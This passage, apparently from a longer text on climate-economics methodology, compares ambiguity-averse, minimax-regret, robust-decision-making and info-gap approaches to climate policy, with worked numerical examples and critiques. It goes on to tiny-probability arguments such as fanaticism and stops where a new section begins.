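A program that halves the loss in every model is worth 15 under averaging, 24 under the penalized rule with ξ = 20, and 30 under the worst-case rule. A program that prevents a loss of 8 in the first model and 15 in the second, but does nothing in the third, is worth 7.7, 1.7 and 0 under the same three rules. Aversion to ambiguity therefore favors policies that help most in the bad models and counts against those that help only in the mild ones.

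The same thing happens with emission cuts. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a publisher's summary of work by Peixin Liu, Hao Wang and Lihong Zhang, gives results from a model with smooth ambiguity aversion. Without ambiguity, the best policy cuts emissions by 51.49% relative to business as usual. Strong aversion to ambiguity about one input at a time changes the best cut as follows:

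| Ambiguous input | Best cut in emissions |
|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 56.93% |
| Economic damage | 54.11% |
| Cost of cutting emissions | 48.79% |

High sensitivity and high damage both make cuts more valuable, so caution about either one calls for larger cuts. But a planner who fears that the cuts themselves will be expensive makes fewer of them. When the damage and the cost are both ambiguous, these effects partly cancel. An analyst who cites "deep uncertainty" to justify stricter policy therefore has to specify which probabilities are in doubt.

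A general result about investment explains the third row. *Ambiguity vs. Risk in Investment Decisions* (Flammer, Giroux and colleagues, 2025) shows that investors will reject some projects with ambiguous returns that they would accept if the returns carried an equivalent known risk. The reverse never happens. But this result concerns ambiguity about the project's own returns. If a project also protects against other things that people fear, aversion to ambiguity may increase investment in it.

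### Research spending and the cost of warming

In the model of Barnett and colleagues, the planner chooses emissions, ordinary investment and spending on research. Research raises the annual chance of a breakthrough that ends emissions from production. The penalized rule adjusts four sets of probabilities: those for the productivity of investment, the response of temperature to emissions, the severity of damage, and the success of research. For a sudden event such as the breakthrough, the imaginary opponent multiplies the annual chance by

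e^((V − V′)/ξ)

where V is welfare before the event and V′ is welfare after it. The adjustment makes good news less likely and bad news more likely.

Barnett and colleagues compared the results with each of the four sources of distrust alone to those with all four together. The table shows the change in the social cost of global warming (the welfare loss from a little more warming, in units of consumption) and the share of output that goes to research. Without any distrust, the research share is 0.63%.

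| Probabilities the planner distrusts | Cost of warming, ξ = 0.1 | Cost of warming, ξ = 0.05 | Research share, ξ = 0.1 | Research share, ξ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature response | 0% | 0% | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| Damage | +4% | +9% | 0.67% | 0.71% |
| Productivity | −1% | −2% | 0.61% | 0.58% |
| Research success | +54% | +144% | 1.23% | 2.23% |
| All four | +73% | +242% | 1.44% | 3.34% |

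Most of the effect comes from doubt about research. Until a breakthrough comes, warming continues and the planner remains exposed to all the other uncertainties, so a delay makes each bit of warming more costly. The effects also reinforce one another, since at ξ = 0.05 all four doubts together raise the cost of warming by 242%, while the separate increases add up to about 150%. Emissions change much less, falling by 3% at ξ = 0.1 and 9% at ξ = 0.05.

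Doubt about the climate models has almost no effect, partly because extreme models are rare among the 144 in the sample. Even at ξ = 0.05, the reweighting raises the average temperature response by only about 5%.

Barnett and colleagues explain why a planner who expects research to fail would spend more on it. They identify two opposing effects of distrust. It makes success look more distant, which discourages spending. But it also makes life without the breakthrough look worse, which increases the gain from success because a breakthrough removes a major source of uncertainty. To separate these effects, they solved a simpler version of the model in which the planner doubts only the breakthrough.

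| ξ | Research share of output |
|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 1.51% |
| 0.05 | 2.83% |
| 0.01 | 2.88% |
| 0.009 | 2.43% |
| 0.008 | 2.00% |
| 0.007 | 1.55% |

Spending rises with aversion at first and falls only when aversion is very high. Even at the most extreme value, it is still twice the level without distrust. For some of these results, leaving aside the weights on climate models, the penalized rule is mathematically equivalent to higher risk aversion in the Epstein-Zin function. Barnett and colleagues equate ξ = 0.1 with a risk aversion of 11 and ξ = 0.05 with 21. By the same conversion, ξ = 0.01 corresponds to 101 and ξ = 0.007 to about 144, while the estimates from finance that DSICE relied on run from about 3 to 11.

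The equivalence also makes the main results harder to interpret. A planner who trusted every probability but had a risk aversion of 21 would behave much like one who had ordinary risk aversion but distrusted the probabilities, so the numbers alone are not enough to tell which description is right.

### Why estimates of the ambiguity premium differ

Jensen and Traeger find almost no effect on the carbon price. They put smooth ambiguity aversion into a version of DICE in which the planner is unsure of climate sensitivity and learns about it from each year's temperature. Very strong aversion raises the social cost of carbon in 2015 by less than $4. In their formula for the price, ambiguity aversion adds two factors. The first, which they call pessimism, multiplies the weight on each possible climate sensitivity by

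φ′(V) / E[φ′(V)]

where V is expected future welfare at that sensitivity and φ is now an increasing function of welfare that curves downward. Low welfare makes φ′ large, so high sensitivities gain weight. In the three-model example with ξ = 20, the corresponding factor for the worst model is about 2.5, which raises its weight from 33% to 82%. The second factor, prudence, raises the price if the planner's aversion to ambiguity declines as welfare improves and the uncertainty leaves average welfare unchanged. In that case, leaving the future better off makes its ambiguity easier to bear. With an exponential φ, aversion does not depend on the level of welfare, and this factor equals 1.

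In contrast, Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen (2024), in *Discounting the Future*, find that ambiguity aversion raises the social cost of carbon by 65% to 83%. Their model treats climate damage as sudden disasters that become more frequent and severe as the planet warms. The planner does not know the probabilities and uses the worst distribution in a given set. This directly raises the social cost of carbon, because the worst distribution implies more harm. But greater fear of disasters also raises the risk premium, and with it the rate at which the planner discounts future damage, which lowers the social cost of carbon. The direct effect is larger with their parameter values. If ψ, the willingness to shift consumption between dates, were 1, uncertainty would not affect the discount rate.

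Jensen and Traeger attribute the large premiums in other studies to worst-case rules, which they regard as infinite aversion to ambiguity, and to a fixed climate policy. If people expect future governments to respond to a high climate sensitivity, the bad cases become less bad and there is less reason to pay extra today. In Jensen and Traeger's own model, the premium on the carbon price approaches 150% in states where the atmosphere holds far more carbon than under the best policy and the planner is still very unsure of the sensitivity. Olijslagers and van Wijnbergen's study has both features that Jensen and Traeger criticize, since its planner uses the worst distribution in the set and its main estimates assume business as usual.

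However, a responsive policy does not always make the premium small. The planner in Barnett and colleagues' model also chooses the best policy in every situation, and distrust still raises the cost of warming by 73% or more. Much of the difference from Jensen and Traeger's result comes from which probabilities the planner distrusts. Jensen and Traeger's planner distrusts only those for climate sensitivity, and Barnett and colleagues also find almost no effect when they limit the distrust to the temperature response.

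Jensen and Traeger conclude that planners can safely use scientists' best-guess probabilities. Their result supports this for moderate uncertainty about climate sensitivity, but they model sensitivity as normally distributed, with a mean of 3°C and a variance of 3. That implies a chance of about 1 in 40,000 of a value above 10°C, compared with 3.5% in Roe and Baker's illustration. They acknowledge that fat tails could increase the premium.

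### The case against ambiguity aversion

These estimates don't show that a government *should* be averse to ambiguity. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein 2008) argues that the Ellsberg choices are mistakes, because anyone who defends them must also defend strange behavior when information arrives over time. Its examples use an urn much like Ellsberg's, and the arithmetic is the same with his colors and prizes.

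Suppose someone follows the worst-case rule and will receive $100 if the ball is yellow. If it is not yellow, they will learn this and then bet on either red or black. They plan to choose black, since black or yellow has a known two-in-three chance of winning. But once they know that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. The lowest expected payoff is now $33 for red and $0 for black, so they abandon the plan and bet on red. They end up winning on red or yellow, the combination they originally ranked lower.

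There are three ways to deal with this conflict:

- A person who does not foresee the switch can end up strictly worse off. If the arrangement costs a dollar, they have paid a dollar for a bet on red or yellow that they could have had free.
- A person who foresees the switch will pay to avoid the information. Under the worst-case rule, a commitment to black or yellow is worth $67, while learning first and then choosing is worth only $33. They would pay up to $33 to stay ignorant.
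- A person who always keeps to the plan will let an earlier purchase affect a choice to which it is irrelevant. Suppose that the $100 for a yellow ball is an optional extra. At a price of $30 they buy it and later bet on black. At $40 they decline it and later bet on red. Yet once they know that the ball is not yellow, the balls and the remaining prizes are the same in both cases.

Hanany and Klibanoff proposed that people keep to the plan by discarding the priors that would lead them to abandon it. In this example, a person who has bought the extra ignores every mix with fewer than 15 black balls. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that beliefs should change only in response to facts. Under this proposal, two people with identical information would hold different beliefs about the color of the ball because one of them had bought the extra.

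They also offer a simpler explanation for the Ellsberg choices. In everyday life, a person who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it, so avoiding such bets is sensible, and people carry the habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the odds. If this is right, the habit is a poor guide to climate policy, since no opponent chooses the climate's sensitivity.

### Replies, and the price of consistency

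Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that paying for a strictly worse result is irrational but attributes the other behavior to a trade-off. A theory of choice can have any two of these properties in full, but not all three: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, making choices depend only on what may still happen (consequentialism), and ensuring that people carry out their plans (dynamic consistency). Expected utility has the last two but lacks the first in full.

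On this view, the person who pays $33 to stay ignorant is paying for commitment, because staying ignorant is the only way they can commit to black. They do not dislike information, which would do them no harm if they could commit to black before learning whether the ball was yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had considered the comparison with commitment and rejected it. They argued that a smoker who throws away cigarettes is resisting an urge that reasoning cannot remove, whereas a person who dislikes the consequences of a decision rule can change the rule.

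Siniscalchi's reply is persuasive for an individual who has thought about the trade-off and accepts it, but it is less helpful to a government. A climate plan lasts a century and passes through many administrations, none of which can bind the next, so a rule that depends on commitment may recommend plans that nobody will carry out.

The main climate applications avoid broken plans by working backward from the future, so that today's decision allows for how later planners will treat ambiguity. Jensen and Traeger report that this lowers the premium. But consistency has a drawback, which the urn example illustrates for the worst-case rule. If the ball is not yellow, a bet on black or yellow pays only if the ball is black, so its worst-case value is $0 because there may be no black balls. The next step back allows for there being no yellow balls either, so the whole bet is valued at $0, although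 it is known to win two times out of three. The two steps rely on incompatible mixes of balls, and the rule no longer leads to the choice that motivated it.

These results weigh against writing a fixed degree of ambiguity aversion into social welfare. Analysts can still calculate how an estimate changes as the probabilities become more pessimistic, because doing so does not require accepting the Ellsberg choices as rational.

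### Choosing how much aversion to allow

Nobody has an intuition for whether ξ should be 20 or 50. Barnett and colleagues follow the statistician I. J. Good's 1952 suggestion to check whether the adjusted probabilities are plausible, rather than choosing a value on society's behalf. The penalized rule multiplies the odds between two models by e^((difference in loss)/ξ). At ξ = 20, the planner in the three-model example acts as if new evidence had favored the worst model over the mildest by 12 to 1. At ξ = 50, the factor is only 2.7. An analyst who considers the models equally credible might accept a factor of 2.7 as a margin of caution, but would need a reason to accept a factor of 12.

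The same check on Barnett and colleagues' results gives these figures:

| Quantity | No distrust | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average temperature response, °C per trillion tons of carbon | 1.86 | 1.89 | 1.95 |
| Average extra steepness of damage at high warming (maximum 0.33) | 0.167 | 0.211 | 0.274 |
| Chance that the breakthrough comes before the news about damage | 60% | 47% | 22% |
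| Median wait for the breakthrough in the simpler model | 33 years | 43 years | 66 years |

The middle column shows a level of pessimism that many experts would recognize. A ten-year delay in a breakthrough that nobody knows how to achieve is well within the range of reasonable disagreement. The last column is harder to accept because it puts the damage curve close to the worst the model allows and doubles the wait. Barnett and colleagues call the shift in the damage probabilities "quite extreme". On this evidence, the 73% increase in the cost of warming is a more reasonable allowance for distrust than the 242% increase.

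A planner who believed the adjusted probabilities and maximized expected utility would choose the same policy as the cautious planner. People who reject ambiguity aversion can therefore still use the results by asking whether they find these pessimistic probabilities credible.

The adjusted probabilities change with the policy, so they are not beliefs in the usual sense. If the program that halves every loss goes ahead, the adjusted weight on the worst of the three models falls from 82% to 60% at the same ξ. There is no new evidence about which model is right, but the program reduces the loss under the worst model, so the rule guards against it less. Analysts should therefore recalculate the weights for each policy and not carry them over to other decisions as if they were a forecast.

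## Comparing policies without probabilities for the models

Except for the worst-case rule, the methods for handling ambiguity start with a weight for each model. Often the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs, which is called deep uncertainty. They can still compare policies by how much worse each could turn out than the best alternative, or by how wrong a forecast could be before a policy failed. These comparisons don't require probabilities for the models, but the results depend heavily on which models and policies the analyst includes.

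### Minimax regret

Suppose a government must choose a climate policy without knowing how harmful warming will be. The table gives each policy's total cost, including emission cuts and climate damage, in three possible worlds.

| Policy | Low damage | Middle damage | High damage | Average cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 10 | 40 | 17.3 | 26 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 | 22 | 11.3 | 8 |
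| Strong | 9 | 12 | 14 | 11.7 | 7 |

The last column comes from minimax regret, a rule that Leonard Savage proposed in 1951:

1. In each world, find the lowest cost that any policy achieves. Here the lowest costs are 2, 8 and 14.
2. Subtract that figure from each policy's cost in the same world. The difference is the policy's regret. The medium policy has regrets of 2, 0 and 8, and the strong policy has regrets of 7, 4 and 0.
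3. Choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

With equal weights, the medium policy has a lower average cost than the strong policy (11.3 against 11.7). The strong policy has the lower maximum regret (7 against 8), so it is the minimax-regret choice. A planner who minimized expected cost and thought the low- and middle-damage worlds equally likely would choose the strong policy only if the high-damage world had a probability above 36%.

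The worst-case rule also favors the strong policy here, but its choice can depend on worlds in which policy hardly matters. If we add a fourth world in which a catastrophe causes a loss of 90 under the weak policy, 91 under the medium one and 92 under the strong one, the worst-case rule favors the weak policy because of a difference of 1 or 2, while minimax regret still favors the strong one. According to lecture slides from cemmap, a British econometrics center, Savage called the worst-case rule "ultra-pessimistic".

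If the planner can divide a budget, minimax regret often favors a mix. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives a formula for two options. Suppose each million dollars saves between 4 and 7 lives in program A and between 3 and 9 in program B. Spending everything on A could save 5 fewer lives per million than spending it on B, and spending everything on B could save 4 fewer than spending it on A. Under the formula, 5/9 of the budget goes to B, which cuts the largest regret to about 2.2 lives per million. The worst-case rule puts everything into A because its minimum is higher.

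### When an extra option changes the choice

If we add a fourth policy to the original table that costs 0, 20 and 50 in the three worlds, its average cost is 23.3 and its largest regret is 36. A planner minimizing expected cost would choose it only if they were more than 83% sure of low damage. But adding it reduces the lowest cost in the low-damage world from 2 to 0, so every other policy's regret there rises by 2. The strong policy's largest regret becomes 9 and the medium policy's stays at 8, so the minimax regret choice switches to the medium policy.

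Chernoff made this objection in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Economists call this principle the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that any policy that is the cheapest in at least one world can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable alternative. In the example, adding an option that gained 24 in the low-damage world and cost 40 in the other two would make the weak policy the minimax-regret choice. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for public projects could exploit this. Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret to help decide each year which network projects to start.

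They also prove that no other continuous rule based on regrets avoids the problem, unless it is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. Minimax regret can select a policy that doesn't minimize expected cost under any probabilities. Suppose one policy costs 4 in both of two worlds, a second costs 0 and 5, and a third costs 5 and 0. The first has the smallest maximum regret, but for any probabilities, the second or the third has an expected cost of 2.5 or less.

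*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives a weaker independence condition that minimax regret does satisfy, under which adding an option that is never strictly the best in any world does not affect the choice. If the fourth policy had cost 3 instead of 0 in the low-damage world, adding it would not have changed the choice. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) argues that violating independence is not a sound reason to dismiss minimax regret, because when the rule selects a single option, no other option is at least as good in every world and better in some. This is a weak defense, since all three original policies meet that condition. A better one is to include every feasible policy from the start, so that nobody can add one later.

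### One hundred models

Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, applied minimax regret to 100 integrated assessment models. They built the models by combining published components in every possible way:

- five standard scenarios for population, income and emissions, known as the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways
- two simple climate models
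- two versions of DICE's cost function for emission cuts, which allow net removal of carbon dioxide from the air after either 2050 or 2100
- five damage functions: one from DICE, one from the GIVE model, two from a synthesis of published estimates, and one by Burke and colleagues (2015) in which warming slows economic growth

For each of the 100 structures, they found the path of emission cuts that gives the highest expected welfare. They then ran every path in every structure, 10,000 combinations in all, and compared each result with that of the best path for that structure. They used probabilities to average over uncertain inputs such as climate sensitivity within each structure, but assigned none to the structures themselves.

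The path with the smallest maximum regret, the minimax-regret path, reaches zero emissions by 2050. The earliest of the 100 paths gets there in 2040, but about 80% do so only after 2050 and 30% after 2100. Under the minimax-regret path, peak warming averages 2.2°C and ranges from 1.8 to 2.6°C across the structures. Across all 10,000 combinations, it averages 2.6°C and reaches 5°C. Rennels and colleagues also found that the path that maximizes average welfare, with all the structures weighted equally, reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years later than the minimax-regret path.

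Rennels and colleagues attribute the faster cuts to the shift from expected welfare to aversion to regret, but another of their results casts doubt on this. The candidate with the lowest *average* regret also reaches zero emissions in 2050. Anderson and Zachary show that average regret and average cost differ only by a constant, so minimizing either one would select the same path from the same set. In the three-policy table, for example, average regret is always 8 less than average cost. But Rennels and colleagues chose the lowest-average-regret path from 100 candidates, each designed for one structure, and optimized the equal-weight path separately. Aversion to regret therefore cannot explain the gap between these two paths, and the limited list of candidates probably does. The minimax-regret path comes from the same list, so the list may also explain part of its thirty-year lead.

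### How the choice of models shapes the result

A stronger argument for fast cuts is that emitting too much causes more regret than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tons of carbon more than the best amount causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting 500 billion tons less. The largest regret from emitting too much is about fifteen times the largest from emitting too little.

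Rennels and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the combination of lasting damage to economic growth and high-emission futures. If warming takes 3% of output each year, output a century from now is 3% lower, but if it takes half a percentage point off the growth rate, output is 39% lower by then. Regret is highest when warming damages growth and governments have followed a slow path, such as one designed for the optimistic first scenario, in which emissions are low even without new policy.

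One of the five damage functions therefore strongly influences the result, and it needed adjustment to run until 2300. Without caps, it gives cold countries such as Finland and Mongolia benefits that reach thousands of times their baseline output, so Rennels and colleagues capped each country's benefits at 500% of baseline output and its losses at 100%. The growth effect is among the most disputed findings in climate economics, but minimax regret gives it full weight once an analyst includes it.

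The costs of cutting emissions vary much less across the 100 structures. Both cost functions come from the 2016 version of DICE and differ only in when net removal becomes possible, although each also has uncertain inputs. Uncertainty about these costs can favor weaker policy, as it did in Liu, Wang and Zhang's model, so a wider range of cost functions might reduce the asymmetry. Rennels and colleagues acknowledge that few suitable cost functions were available. Their model also leaves out learning, so a government can't slow its cuts if damage turns out to be mild. A higher discount rate generally leads to slower cuts, but the asymmetry persists at the one higher rate they tried.

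In this study, adding another candidate path would not change the regret of the existing ones, because the benchmark in each structure is already the best path for that structure. Chernoff's objection therefore barely applies here, and the choice of structures matters much more. Anderson and Zachary prove that when the policy is a single adjustable number, such as a carbon tax, one or two scenarios are enough to determine the minimax-regret choice under fairly general conditions. Similarly, in the three-policy table, removing the middle-damage world would not change any policy's largest regret.

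### Four criteria in one model

Minimax regret can fail if the range of possible worlds has no limit, because the largest regret may then be infinite. Anthoff and Tol faced this problem in the FUND model, where average welfare had not converged after 10,000 runs. They replaced the maximum with a high percentile of regret and compared the result with three other criteria. Each policy was a worldwide carbon tax that starts in 2010 and rises with the interest rate. They tested starting taxes from $0 to $500 per ton of carbon, in steps of $10.

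| Criterion | Best starting tax |
|---|---|
| Highest average welfare | $120 |
| Smallest regret, median or 75th percentile | $100 |
| Smallest regret, 90th percentile | $140 |
| Smallest regret, 95th to 99.5th percentile | $170 |
| Smallest regret, 99.9th percentile | $100 |
| Least tail risk, worst half of outcomes | $150 |
| Least tail risk, worst 25% or 10% | $110 |
| Least tail risk, worst 5% | $120 |
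| Least tail risk, worst 1% | $330 |
| Thinnest tail | $50 |

(A tax of $120 per ton of carbon is about $33 per ton of carbon dioxide.)

Anthoff and Tol added the tail-risk criterion because regret does not measure how well off people are. In a disastrous world where policy makes little difference, regret is small even though welfare is very low, and a small improvement there might matter more than a large one in a mild world. Tail risk is the sum of welfare over the runs that fall below a cutoff taken from the no-policy distribution. Because welfare in FUND is a large positive number that differs only modestly between most runs, minimizing this sum roughly means minimizing the number of runs below the cutoff, with little regard for how bad they are. The result also depends on where the tail begins. If the tail is the worst 0.1% of outcomes, any tax of $20 or more eliminates the measured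 risk.

The last criterion picks the tax at which the running average of welfare comes closest to settling. It relies on the time-series test whose suitability Anthoff and Tol later questioned. The criterion barely distinguishes between taxes, with p-values of 0.062 at $50 and 0.064 at $110. In one passage, the working paper also gives $110 as the best tax.

None of the criteria supports an arbitrarily high tax. In FUND, a very high tax slows growth enough to make poor outcomes more likely again. This is evidence against reading Weitzman's dismal theorem as a case for unlimited spending, though it comes from a single model with one set of costs. Average welfare falls more steeply when the tax is too low than when it is too high. Rennels and colleagues found an asymmetry in the same direction.

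### Robust decision making

Regret can also help analysts explore a decision without a fixed rule for making it. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), set out such a method for the research organization RAND, called robust decision making. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate it with a study by Robalino and Lempert of whether governments should subsidize clean technology as well as tax carbon:

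1. *Build a simulation.* Robalino and Lempert modeled a varied population of energy users whose choices affect the economy and one another.
2. *Choose policies to compare.* They considered a tax, a subsidy, and both together.
3. *Limit the inputs to plausible ranges.* A search algorithm then selected 1,611 combinations of inputs to represent the much larger set of possible futures.
4. *Calculate regret.* They varied the five most important inputs and compared each policy with the best of the three in every future.
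5. *Find the conditions that favor each policy.* The combination could beat the tax alone if users' preferences varied and either the technology benefited from scale or users learned about it by adopting it.
6. *Look for counterexamples* in the full range of futures, revise the policies and repeat.

The sixth step most clearly distinguishes the method from minimax regret. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* describes a cycle in which analysts identify the futures where a promising strategy fails and weigh the drawbacks of protecting against them. For example, a policymaker might find that a medium policy fails only in high-damage worlds, then commit to tightening it if early signs of high damage appear.

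The usual goal is a policy that performs acceptably in as many futures as possible, which requires a definition of "acceptable". Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance on how small a regret has to be. If regrets of up to 7 are acceptable in the three-policy table, the strong policy passes in all three worlds and the others each pass in two. If the limit is 2, the weak and medium policies each still pass in two worlds, but the strong policy passes in only one.

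### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it could be before a policy failed to meet a stated requirement. The analyst sets a minimum acceptable result r* and defines a range of possible values U(α) around the estimate that widens as α increases. The robustness of policy d is then

the largest α for which r(d, u) ≥ r* for every u in U(α)

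Suppose u measures how harmful warming is, with a best estimate of 1. The weak policy costs 2 + 8u, the medium policy 5 + 4u and the strong policy 10 + u. The requirement is that total cost stays within a limit, and the table shows the largest error in u at which each policy is certain to meet that requirement.

| Limit on total cost | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12.5% | 50% | 0% |
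| 12 | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 20 | 125% | 275% | 900% |

The medium policy is the most robust at a limit of 11, but the strong policy is the most robust at 12 or 20. The analyst therefore needs a good reason for the limit and should show how the ranking changes with it.

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, is the method's most persistent critic. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), part of a website devoted to this criticism, links the method to the worst-case rule and quotes Ben-Haim's claim that it differs from that rule because the analyst never has to specify how wrong the model is. Both points have merit, since the calculation looks for the worst case within each range, but the analyst does not have to fix the size of the range in advance.

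A more practical weakness is that the answer depends on how the analyst measures error. If climate sensitivity and economic growth are both uncertain, for example, the analyst has to decide whether a 50% error in one is comparable to a 50% error in the other. The philosopher Jan Sprenger raised this problem in 2011, and also doubted whether the method suits climate science, where a system can respond abruptly. If damage jumped at some threshold, a policy that performed well near the best estimate could still perform badly past the threshold.

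### Whether the choice of models hides probabilities

The main objection to all these methods is that they still rely on judgments of probability, made when the analyst chooses the set of models. Leaving a model out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Anderson and Zachary argue that minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. In robust decision making, an analyst who finds that a policy succeeds in "most" futures has counted them, which gives each one equal weight.

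Manski replies that the set of possibilities is subjective but not arbitrary, because it should combine plausible theory with the available data. Deciding whether a model is credible also requires less knowledge than deciding how probable it is. Climate scientists have no agreed way to rank their models, and Manski notes that studies usually include whichever models the participating teams submit. Averaging the models' predictions is not clearly better. The average often has a smaller error than the typical model, but this can follow from arithmetic alone. If two models predict 2°C and 4°C of warming and the truth is 2°C, the average prediction has a squared error of 1, which is lower than the models' mean squared error of 2 even though the first model was exactly right.

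Equal weights also depend on the choice of models, because each added version of a world gives that world more weight. If an analyst adds a second, nearly identical version of the high-damage world to the three-policy table, the average cost rises to 14 for the medium policy and 12.25 for the strong one, so equal weights now favor the strong policy. The duplicate doesn't affect minimax regret, which depends on which extreme worlds are in the set, not on how many versions of each there are. Manski's reply therefore works best when researchers agree on the extremes, which they don't for growth damage.

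We can sometimes rank policies by their chance of success without knowing the probabilities. Ben-Haim (2012) argues that robust choices are sometimes also good bets in probabilistic terms. In the info-gap example with a cost limit of 12, the strong policy succeeds if u is at most 2, the medium policy if u is at most 1.75 and the weak policy if u is at most 1.25. The strong policy is therefore at least as likely to succeed as the others under any distribution for u. With several uncertain inputs, this need not hold.

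When the probabilities matter, an analyst can calculate which ones would change the decision. Robalino and Lempert mapped their results this way and found that the tax and subsidy together were the better policy when high climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions both had at least moderate probabilities. In the three-policy table, if the other two worlds are equally likely, people who disagree about the probability of high damage only need to settle whether it is above 36%.

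Anderson and Zachary suggest using whatever partial judgments about probability people can agree on. Suppose they agree only that the high-damage world is no more likely than the middle-damage one. The planner can then compare each policy's highest expected regret across all probabilities consistent with that judgment. It is 14 for the weak policy, 4 for the medium one and 7 for the strong one, so this judgment alone changes the choice from the strong policy to the medium one.

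## Judging an estimate that rests on a tiny probability of an enormous outcome

When an analyst does assign probabilities, a single unlikely outcome can determine the expected value. *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares charity A, which saves one life for certain, with charity B, which has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. B has an expected value of 10 lives, although it will probably save nobody. If B instead offers a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives, its expected value rises to 1,000 lives, but choosing it looks much less reasonable. Philosophers have shown that every general rule for such choices has consequences that are hard to accept. Two practical corrections, for flawed models and for selection, apply whichever rule an analyst adopts.

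### Signs that the tail decides the answer

The most direct check is to multiply the probability of the extreme outcome by ten and recalculate. If the estimate also rises almost tenfold, it rests on that outcome. When a study publishes only a mean and some percentiles, a reader can compare the mean with that of a lognormal distribution fitted to the same percentiles. *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor* (Frank, 2017) reproduces social costs of carbon that Dietz calculated with PAGE, with η = 3 and losses capped at 99% of consumption. The last column adds the lognormal mean.

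| Emissions | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile | Lognormal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | $5 | $346 | $1,359 | $352 |
| Stabilization at 550 parts per million | $4 | $224 | $335 | $92 |

In the first row, the lognormal accounts for the whole mean. In the second, the reported mean is 2.4 times the lognormal's, which suggests that more than half of it comes from a few extreme runs. Stabilization lowers the 95th percentile by three-quarters but the mean by only a third. At the 99% cap, an extra dollar counts a million times as much as it does without climate damage, so the second mean depends heavily on the cap.

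An estimate can also rest on a tiny *difference* in probability. Tarsney (2026) points out in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that most real cases take this form. If a program lowers the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9.9999%, neither extinction nor survival is improbable, but the program's value rests on a one-in-a-million change in probability.

### Three unattractive options

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had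 less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working.

Any rule for ranking such gambles must do at least one of three things:

- *Let tiny chances of vast value dominate.* For any sure gain and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- *Ignore some chances of arbitrarily great value.* At some point, no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. They call this timidity.
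- *Rank gambles inconsistently.* Each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

These are the only three options. If a larger prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability, a finite number of trades leads from a certain prize to a gamble with any probability above zero. If the ranking is also consistent, that gamble must be better than the original certain prize.

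Maximizing expected value is reckless when value has no upper limit. Capping utility or ignoring small probabilities makes a rule timid. Few people defend the third option, inconsistent rankings, because someone who has them can pay for a series of trades and end up where they started.

### The case for letting long shots dominate

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for the first option, now usually called fanaticism. Its main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life and on research with a minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson agrees that choosing the research seems wrong but doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

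Wilkinson's stronger arguments concern what follows from rejecting fanaticism. Suppose someone limits the influence of long shots with the utility function x/(x + 100), where x is the total value of the world's history, measured in good lives. Starting from zero, they prefer a 10% chance of adding 20 lives to adding one life for certain (0.017 against 0.010). If both prizes are 1,000 times as large, they prefer the sure gain (0.91 against 0.10), although the odds and the ratio between the prizes are the same. If they then learn that ancient Egypt contained 100,000 good lives, they switch back to the long shot, even though nothing they do can affect those lives. Wilkinson finds it absurd that a decision about the present should depend on facts about ancient Egypt.

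A rule that ignores probabilities below a fixed threshold avoids these two results but is extremely sensitive to small differences in probability near the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas note that such a rule can rank a chance of creating 10^80 lives no higher than a chance of creating one life, when the second chance is larger by two trillionths of a percent.

However, fanaticism also leads to strange rankings. The St. Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible payoff adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, so someone who maximizes expected value prefers the gamble to any amount it could actually pay. After seeing the result of one such gamble, they would trade that result, whatever it was, for a second, independent gamble of the same kind, even though the two were equally good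 beforehand. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless rule allows gambles that are better than all of their own outcomes, unless it violates an even more basic principle.

Infinite value makes the problem worse. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* observes that fanaticism ranks any nonzero probability of infinite value above any certainty of finite value, which suggests that we should pursue only infinite value. This holds even if we are almost sure that infinite value is impossible.

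### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

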